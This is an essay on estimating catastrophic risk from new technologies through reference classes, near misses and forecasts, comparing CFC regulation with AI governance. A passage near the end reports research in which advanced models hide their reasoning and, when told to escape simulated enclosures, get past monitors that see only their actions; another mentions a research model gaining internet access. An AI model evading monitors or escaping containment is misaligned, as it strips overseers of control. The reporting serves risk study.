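The rule for choosing which technologies to count has to apply to harmless ones too. CFCs looked safe in 1930, so a list of inventions that seemed threatening when they were new would leave them out, along with every other near-miss technology. A list that includes them must also include everything that looked about as safe, which adds thousands of solvents, plastics, dyes and fertilisers. Four dangerous cases among 5,000 would give an estimate of only 0.09%. People who collect near misses often count the hidden dangers but forget to add the harmless products to the total.

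The longer list isn't automatically better, however. A rate averaged over hairbrushes and zips is a poor guide to the danger of an invention that can copy itself or stay in the air for a century. A low rate per invention is also less reassuring than it looks, because it applies to more inventions. A 40.9% chance for each of the next ten technologies and a 4.5% chance for each of the next hundred both imply about four dangerous ones, so a rate means little unless its author also states how many inventions of that kind to expect.

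### Potential and outcome

All these figures are for catastrophic potential. No technology has yet caused a global catastrophe, so with ten technologies on the list, the estimate for actual catastrophes is 0.5/11, or 4.5%. When *k* is zero, the formula simplifies to 1/(2*n* + 2), which Freitas-Groff applies to human extinction.

He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to extinction or something like it. When he grouped them into ten categories, the chance of extinction within ten years of the next such invention was 4.5%. When he counted some 90 inventions individually, it was about 0.5%. (His figure of 5% for nine categories covers the first fifty years after an invention.) He also used the share of today's emerging technologies that plausibly threaten extinction to estimate how many past inventions would have alarmed him. That gave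 a chance of 5.9%, which corresponds to a list of seven or eight inventions.

He then asked how high the risk could be without making the clean record very surprising. If each invention has a chance *p* of causing extinction, the chance that *n* in a row do not is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 1% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), which is 36.9% for ten categories and 4.9% for some 90 inventions. Ten harmless categories are therefore too few to rule out, with 99% confidence, that one threatening invention in three wipes out humanity, though hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high.

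Freitas-Groff treats both kinds of figure as upper limits, partly because the prior starts at 50%, which is far too high for extinction. The choice of prior also matters a lot when nothing has happened yet. For the same ten categories, another common prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, would give 8.3% instead of 4.5%. With four dangerous cases in ten, the two priors give 41.7% and 40.9%, so the choice hardly matters.

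His other reason is that the calculation ignores everything else people know, including that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. This reason is weaker, because for nearly all of that time nobody had invented anything that could threaten the species. He gives this reference class much less weight than some others. His overall estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

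The chance that a new technology causes a catastrophe is the chance that it has the potential to cause one, multiplied by the chance that this potential is realised. If nuclear weapons are the only dangerous case among ten, the first chance is 13.6%. One technology has then had the potential without causing a catastrophe, so by the same formula the second chance is 0.5/2, or 25%, and the product is 3.4%. If four of the ten are dangerous, the first chance rises to 40.9%, but the second falls to 0.5/5, or 10%, because four technologies have then had the potential without causing a catastrophe. The product is 4.1%.

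In this simple model, whether nuclear weapons are unique makes little difference to the chance of an actual catastrophe, because every technology added to the dangerous list is also one more that hasn't caused a catastrophe. It matters a lot for explaining why most inventions haven't caused one. If nuclear weapons are unique, most inventions are safe in themselves, but if they aren't, many are dangerous and something has usually prevented the worst outcomes.

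The 10% figure is probably too low, because three of the four near misses could still end in catastrophe. People still have nuclear weapons, enhance pathogens and burn fossil fuels. Only the CFC case is close to finished.

### Counting catastrophes instead of inventions

Another method is to count disasters, whether or not technology was involved. One such count, based on Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, includes 17 events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of them have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. It is still hard to define a single event, since the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China appears twice, as a war and as a famine.

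Among these events, a disaster that kills ten times as many people is roughly ten times as rare. Extending that pattern, rather than counting disasters of that size, gives a rate of 0.2% a year for disasters that kill 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years. In the historical record, the number of catastrophes seems to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because people kept better records. It then falls sharply after about 1950, and nobody knows whether the lower rate will last.

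This count makes technology's clean record look less significant. If a nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity, historians would list it under wars and might list most of its victims under famines. They would count an engineered disease as an epidemic. Technology may do most of its damage by making old kinds of disaster worse. If so, looking for a separate class of technological catastrophes is partly a mistake.

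The same lists suggest a better way to narrow the reference class. Nearly every event that reached a large part of the world either started out very large, like a change in climate, or could spread, like a contagious disease or an organised army. Enhanced pathogens and mirror bacteria could also spread. CFCs resembled the events that started large, because wind mixed them through the whole atmosphere. Leaded petrol had neither feature to the same degree, since its worst effects were near roads.

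### Whether survival biases the record

Nobody can look back on a disaster that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical records therefore make such disasters look rarer than they are.

Ćirković and his colleagues give the example of a volcanic eruption so large that humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of one in every million years. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of them. People would also be alive on the 500 planets that had no eruption, so 550 planets would have someone left to study geology. Only 50 of those, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past, while the true chance is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier, and for events that are certain to kill everyone, they conclude that "we should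 have no confidence" in estimates based on history.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had made the same complaint about the safety argument for particle accelerators.

Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that these arguments leave out half the evidence. Survivors will tend to see fewer eruptions than the real rate would suggest, but their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

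Suppose a longer history of 22 periods includes two eruptions, both of which people survived. If *P* is the chance of an eruption in each period, the probability of this history is 231 × *P*² × (1 − *P*)²⁰ × 0.1². The last factor, the chance of surviving both eruptions, doesn't depend on *P*, so it can't help us choose between values of *P*. The rest of the expression is about 5,000 times larger if *P* is one in 11, the rate in the record, than if it is one in two. A rate of one in two would almost certainly have produced more eruptions and killed everybody long ago.

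Thomas also imagines a Martian who would be alive whatever happened on Earth. She can plainly treat the Earth's quiet history as evidence that eruptions are rare. A person on Earth knows the same facts about volcanoes, and Thomas sees no reason why they should imply anything different for an Earthling. He thinks people go wrong by comparing humanity to a group chosen because its members survived. If a doctor seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence that the diet works, because the doctor chose them for their age. Their long lives would be impressive evidence if the doctor had picked them when they were young and all ten had reached 100.

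His argument depends on a contested view about how people should reason when the number of observers is uncertain. Rose (2024) opened an online discussion of the paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, in which Lukas Finnveden tested this with an example involving two planets. The risk of extinction per period is either 50% or 10%, and both are equally likely at the start. After one period of survival, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the higher risk to 35.7%. If people reason as though they were random picks from everyone who ever lives, it falls to 38.5%. Survival is evidence for the lower risk in both cases, and Finnveden doubts that any large bias exists.

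Thomas seems to be right, but the dispute matters less for the 10% threshold than for extinction. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the other nine-tenths could still record it. Even under the formula that Ćirković and his colleagues use, a 90% chance of survival would make the true risk at most 11% higher than an estimate based on the record. They focus mainly on natural hazards and say that deep history is generally of little help in estimating man-made ones.

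Survival can also be weak evidence because it was fairly likely anyway. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, starts from a 25% chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war and a 4% chance each year of another crisis as bad, which together give a 1% annual risk of nuclear war. At that rate, the chance of 62 years without one is about 54%, so its absence since 1962 is not very surprising. How far this should lower the estimate depends on how confident someone was in the 1%. Someone who thought the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 5% should lower the estimate to 0.64%, while someone who was almost certain should lower it only to 0.99%. Dynomight recommends the larger change because nobody understands international politics well enough to be almost certain.

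The Jeffreys prior carries very little weight against new evidence, so ten uneventful categories are enough to lower its estimate from 50% to 4.5%.

### Missing cases and famous ones

We can count a technology as a near miss only after someone has discovered its danger. If manufacturers had abandoned CFCs in 1960 for something cheaper, we might still think the gases were harmless.

Nobody knows how many near-miss technologies there are. If people recognise only one in four, and CFCs are the only one recognised so far, three more are missing. On a list of 100 technologies that includes four dangerous ones, adding those three to the dangerous ones would raise the estimated share of dangerous technologies from 4.5% to 7.4%.

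There are reasons to think few near misses have gone unrecognised. A hazard big enough to kill a tenth of humanity should usually give some sign while it is growing, as the ozone hole did, so a product that billions of people have used for fifty years is unlikely to carry an undetected one. Unrecognised near misses are most likely among new technologies and ones that people gave up early for unrelated reasons. Without Johnston and Crutzen's work on nitrogen oxides, for example, people might not have noticed the possible effect of Boeing's cancelled supersonic airliner on ozone.

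Lists of near misses overrepresent memorable cases. After an accident, investigators search for earlier warnings and nearly always find some, but nobody catalogues the similar warnings that led to nothing. Almost everyone who writes about near misses includes CFCs, because the story has a hole in the ozone layer, a Nobel Prize and a single inventor who was also responsible for leaded petrol. Writers leave out solvents that turned out to be fine, which have no such story.

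People also tend to make escapes sound narrower than they were when they retell them, as in the popular story about NASA's ozone satellite and the idea that industry chose chlorine over bromine on a whim.

But people who doubt warnings also collect good stories. Lewis did, and so did the critics who supplied most of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases, so it is hard to say which way the overall bias runs. A fairer method would be to draw up the list before looking at what happened. For example, one could take every industrial chemical that companies made in large amounts in 1970 and ask how many could have caused a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff took a step in this direction by using a timeline of inventions, but he still picked the threatening ones by his own judgement.

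### When a near miss should be reassuring

People usually find near misses more reassuring than they should. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations learn less from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers count them as successes and then feel safer. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, "by chance", did not. People who think of such an event as a disaster that didn't happen go on to take bigger risks.

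Emphasising luck helps only a little. When the researchers described a near miss as a lucky escape, people took about as many precautions as those who had heard of no near miss.

It is sometimes reasonable to feel reassured by near misses. The risk of an accident is the number of near misses multiplied by the chance that one of them goes wrong. If an industry already knows that chance fairly well, more near misses mean more danger. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (National Academies, 2004) notes that aviation and nuclear power have long searched for warning signs because accidents are too rare to learn much from. When nobody knows the chance of a near miss going wrong, one that ends well also suggests that such events seldom end badly. A worker who has seen a hundred small leaks and no explosion has some reason to think that leaks rarely cause explosions.

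Nobody knows well how often a new technology is dangerous, or how often a dangerous one leads to catastrophe. A new near miss should therefore raise the first estimate and may lower the second. How much it should lower the second depends on what prevented the disaster and whether the same thing would work again.

If chance prevented a catastrophe, there is little reason to lower the estimated risk from future technologies. The physicists who misjudged the yield of Castle Bravo could not assume that their next mistake would matter less. A fixed fact of nature, such as the scarcity of bomb materials, protects people from one technology but gives no information about the danger of the next.

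A successful correction is more reassuring if other people could have made it without the same luck. The ozone case is fairly reassuring because NASA would probably have found the hole soon without the British team. It should lower the estimated risk from other slow pollutants that scientists can measure in the air and that a few large companies make. The history of leaded petrol should raise the estimate again for products whose makers pay for all the research. Neither case helps much in estimating the risk from a contagious microbe, because the Montreal Protocol worked over decades and a pandemic can spread around the world in months.

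## What the record says about advanced AI

Any probability of an AI disaster estimated from past technologies depends almost entirely on which cases the forecaster picks. Comparing how people discovered and controlled earlier hazards is more informative. It doesn't produce a probability, but it can help assess whether people would notice the danger from advanced AI in time and act on it, as governments eventually did with CFCs.

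### Where a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 comes from

Freitas-Groff based his probability range for human extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 on five kinds of cases that might be comparable. For each, he estimated how likely extinction or something like it would be within fifty years.

| Reference class | What he estimates | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
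| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | Chance of 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The high end of Freitas-Groff's range comes from what humans did to other animals. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after people arrived, as did 67% of the genera, or groups of closely related species. Taken alone, the loss of genera implies a risk of 67%, but other intelligent animals caused no such extinctions, so Freitas-Groff adjusts for them. Spreading the loss over the four living genera of great apes lowers the risk to about 17%, which matches the top of his overall range, and spreading it over all 72 genera of primates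 lowers it to 0.9%. The estimate therefore depends on how intelligent an animal must be to count.

How suddenly a newcomer arrives also seems to matter. People wiped out an estimated 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they appeared suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees a rough parallel with an AI whose abilities improve very fast.

He doesn't say which class sets the low end, but the known extinction threats give by far the lowest figures. The highest of these, 0.056%, comes from extending the pattern of past bioterrorist attacks to 8 billion deaths, which gives about 0.0011% a year. He expects this class to understate the risk from AI, because killing everyone by accident is very hard and an AI with its own goals might do it on purpose.

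Neither humans nor asteroids are a close comparison for advanced AI. Over thousands of years, humans hunted animals and took their habitats, and the animals had no say in what humans were like, whereas people design AI systems and can test them. An asteroid has no abilities at all. Past inventions fall in between, but none could pursue a goal without a person directing it. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to intelligent species and the next most to known threats. In replies to readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said his own final estimates were higher than these starting points.

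His range also covers only extinction, a far stricter test than the death of a tenth of humanity. He estimates that AI might come to control 5–60% of the resources now available to people. Humans use about half of the world's land, yet most other species have survived so far. An AI could similarly take over a large share of these resources, and cause a global catastrophe in the process, without killing everyone.

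### Whether any past case is close enough

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI has no usable reference class. The main uncertainties are whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and they think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about either. Asteroids are a rare exception among threats to humanity, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a large one should happen.

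They argue that without such data, forecasters are guessing. They cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

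A good track record doesn't show whose guess is better. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. She would badly exaggerate every one-in-a-million risk. But under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than a forecaster without this habit.

This is a good reason not to treat 3% as a measurement, but it doesn't make the risk low. Anyone who rejects every reference class has no grounds for saying either 0.01% or 10%. Being unsure which forecast is right also tends to leave the estimate well above the lower one. Someone who gives 3% and 0.38% equal weight should settle on about 1.7%.

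Narayanan and Kapoor offer reasons to think the estimates are inflated. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some scoring rules set an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. But nobody knows how large these biases are. Other biases may lower the estimates, since a person who thinks AI is extremely dangerous might refuse to work on it.

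Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is mainly about what governments may do. A state that restricts what people can build should be able to explain why, and a panel's guess that the risk is 3% is a poor explanation. That seems right, though a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative lessons, which do not require a reference class.

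### Forecasts from 2026

Newer forecasts cover catastrophes as well as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The usual definition of a global catastrophe allows twice as long. The answers depended on how quickly AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

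| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity died. Most AI experts expect a disaster that could serve as such a warning. Their median estimate was a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050.

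If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. That is about 0.2% a year, roughly the rate implied by the count of past wars, famines and epidemics. But the median expert attributes two-thirds of the risk in this scenario to AI, and so expects the older kinds of disaster to be less frequent than they were in the past. The match with the historical rate may be a coincidence, and it doesn't confirm the forecast.

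Some prominent researchers are more worried. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Journalists have more reason to report a frightening estimate than a reassuring one, so these two views are weak evidence of what a typical researcher thinks. A survey is better evidence, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes one in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most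 advanced AI. However, someone could support that policy while thinking that the chance of catastrophe is only 1%.

### What the forecasters got wrong

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Live Science's *Why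 would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that AI agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof.

Some forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecaster expected a FrontierMath score of 40% for 2025, which was almost exactly right. The same group expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where AI reached 72.6%, and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

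Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives some evidence that people who were wrong about AI's progress are not necessarily wrong about its danger. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%, but AI did it in July 2025. When the institute ranked everyone by accuracy on all 38 questions, the most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the least accurate. This result supports neither the more worried forecasters nor the less worried ones, and it is a weak test because many of the questions concerned things like the price of hydrogen.

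Ability is also only one part of the risk. A catastrophe would require someone to misuse a system or lose control of it, and existing defences to fail. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far, even though it did better in mathematics than they predicted. AI's effects on the world can evidently lag far behind its test scores.

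Faster progress should still raise the estimate somewhat. Suppose the slow and rapid scenarios in the 2026 survey were the only possibilities, and someone gave the rapid one a 25% chance. Using the experts' figures of 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one, that person would estimate the risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If the recent results persuaded them that the rapid scenario had a 50% chance, their estimate would rise to 6%. Both estimates depend on the experts' figures, which mathematics tests cannot check.

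### How earlier hazards compare

The history of control gives no probability, but it does show which conditions made a hazard easier or harder to deal with.

| Technology | Years from first use to recognised hazard | Who recognised it | Whether people could measure the harm | Producers | Substitutes | Gain from going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None for blast, 37 for nuclear winter | Physicists, then atmospheric chemists | Blast yes, global effects only in models | Nine states | None with the same deterrent effect | Military security |
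| CFCs | More than 40 | University chemists | Yes, in the air | A few large companies | Cheap ones within years | Small |
| Leaded petrol | None | Doctors and chemists | Yes, in blood | A few companies | Alcohol | Cheap fuel |
| Pathogen enhancement | None | Biologists | Only after an accident | Specialist laboratories | Safer experiments, for some purposes | Disputed medical benefits |
| Mirror life | Not yet made | Biologists, including some who had hoped to make it | Only by making it | None | Mirror molecules | Small |
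| Advanced AI | None: people feared it decades ahead | Computer scientists, including its developers | Abilities yes, danger only partly | A few leading companies, with others close behind | None as versatile | Very large |

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it and changing it is expensive. CFCs fit the dilemma well, because nobody in 1930 had a reason to choose a different refrigerant, and by 1974 a large industry had grown up around CFCs.

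Leaded petrol doesn't fit the dilemma, because experts warned about it before most drivers were using it but lost the argument. Scientists seem to have avoided the dilemma with mirror life by working out the danger before there was anything to give up.

AI is an unusual case of Collingridge's dilemma. People warned about the general danger long before there was a product, but the details depend on how particular systems behave, and researchers can study those only once someone has built them. Companies then deploy the systems within months, so there may be little or no time when people understand a system well but don't yet depend on it. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can easily correct or withdraw. For AI, that would mean keeping older ways of working in place for a while, even where they cost more.

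### Technologies that people turned down

A common objection to any attempt at restraint is that people never give up a technology this valuable. The research group AI Impacts looked for counterexamples. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researchers have studied, with rough estimates of what people gave up:

- Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
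- Nuclear power would have been worth $1–10 billion a year, and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives, to countries that restricted it.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic.

CFCs appear only on a longer list of plausible cases that the group has not investigated. They would be a much weaker example of resisted temptation, because cheap substitutes removed most of the temptation.

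AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes the restraint largely to social norms. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a leading journal defied the norm, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would have lost its reputation and perhaps its business. Regulators also had little reason to take risks, since people blame them when something they approve goes badly but seldom thank them when it goes well.

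Restrictions on use also slowed development. In the early years of nuclear power, each doubling of capacity made new plants cheaper by a constant proportion. From about 1970, opposition and regulation led companies to build fewer plants and learn less, so the technology stayed expensive and was easier to reject.

These cases are weaker evidence about AI than the sums of money suggest. Most of the benefits would have been spread over the whole public, which AI Impacts regards as the biggest reason to doubt that anyone was strongly tempted. A vaccine maker earns little extra from the lives that an earlier vaccine saves, whereas an AI company can charge for what its systems do. The three cases show that societies can refuse something valuable, but it is unclear whether the restraint was wise. AI Impacts thinks the public is gravely mistaken to support the present rules on nuclear safety.

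Norms may also have less influence over AI. The taboo on geoengineering worked in a small field at an early stage, while thousands of people have already built careers on AI. Dangerous AI training may also be harder to recognise than a nuclear reactor under construction, which is easy to identify, because a data centre doing it may look just like one that is updating a search engine. Holding a product back from the public may not stop its development, because a company can keep using an AI internally to help build the next one.

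AI Impacts' most important doubt is about how much failure people can tolerate. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so rules that prevent most accidents prevent most of the harm. If a single very powerful AI could endanger the whole world, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be enough. People disagree about whether one system could do that.

### How fast AI is changing and who can check it

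AI's abilities have grown much faster than governments usually act. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

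Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. Governments took two years to agree on limits for CFCs after British scientists reported the ozone hole, and people regard this as fast. If the AI trend continued for two years, 27 hours would become 2,700, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The trend could slow down or stop, and the length of the software tasks AI can complete is not a measure of danger. But anyone drafting an AI treaty would have to write it for systems far more capable than those they could test.

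The evidence about danger is harder to get. Researchers can partly supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that this kind of supervision is becoming less reliable. The most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told them to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

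These tests show what models can do on request, not what they would do unprompted. Even so, the trend is the reverse of what happened with CFCs, where measurements of the atmosphere kept improving while the gas stayed the same.

Outsiders also depend on the companies for much of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published the following month, examines how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic gave METR internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to rely on data that a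 producer controls, as it did with leaded petrol. Anthropic did, however, let outsiders examine its data and publish an unwelcome conclusion.

### Pauses and proposed laws

AI companies have begun to pause work for short periods without a law requiring it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

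Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and said no incident had prompted it. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

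These pauses show that a company can choose to stop, at least briefly, but they gain very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues at the company and its competitors carry on.

Amodei therefore wants legislation that binds every leading company, though he opposes a general pause. His outline includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Because developers can use a model they haven't released to the public, companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. At METR's current rate, that wait is between half and four-fifths of a doubling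 period.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can afford assessments and waiting periods that might ruin a small one. But rules can still work when the companies supporting them benefit. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and the treaty it came to support worked. A better test is whether the rules apply to the companies that proposed them, and whether somebody independent can check that they comply.

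On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In the institute's survey, the median expert gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's first release on safety grounds by 2030. The order did not count towards that question because the models had already been released.

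Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put less weight on controlling the companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will largely depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence and want governments to reform their institutions.

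Resilience would help against many kinds of harm, whichever company or country caused them, and people can support it without agreeing on the probability of extinction. It suits cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, the events that experts in the 2026 survey thought most likely. It would help less against a catastrophe that spreads too quickly for anyone to recover and learn from it. If AI's abilities keep doubling every few months, institutions may also have less time to adapt than the years they needed for earlier technologies.

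### Easier than CFCs in some ways, harder in others

AI is in some ways easier to govern than CFCs were. Warnings came before the product, so governments don't have to wait for a chance discovery. A few companies lead the field and train their models in very large data centres. Some of their leaders are asking for binding rules, which DuPont did only after more than a decade of resistance. Most people use the strongest models over the internet, on computers the developers control, so the developers can withdraw a model within minutes, whereas nobody could remove CFCs from the atmosphere.

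That last advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then copy the model and run it privately, and no one can recall it. A stolen model would be just as hard to recover. CFCs eventually break down, and a country that stops making them adds no more to the problem, but someone with a copy of a model can keep improving it.

The biggest difference between CFCs and general-purpose AI is the availability of substitutes. Companies could replace a CFC with another refrigerant and go on selling refrigerators, so the Montreal Protocol required them only to change an ingredient. Nothing else does everything that a general-purpose AI does. Developers could offer narrower systems for tasks such as designing drugs, but customers would notice the difference. A government that thinks AI will decide its military strength also has a reason to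 refuse even a fair agreement.

There is also no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. Governments could write the Montreal Protocol in tonnes of named gases, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, and then compare the results with measurements of the air. A limit on the computing power used to train AI models would be easier to check than a limit on danger, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the limit would need frequent revision. Countries revised the limits on CFCs repeatedly, but at meetings held years apart.

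A treaty on AI might also have to work better than the one on CFCs did. The factories that secretly made CFC-11 were tolerable because they would have delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. If the harm from AI comes from many separate accidents and crimes, a few violators would be similarly tolerable, because rules that most companies follow would prevent most of the damage. But if the main danger is one system that nobody can control, a single developer outside the agreement could be enough to cause a disaster.
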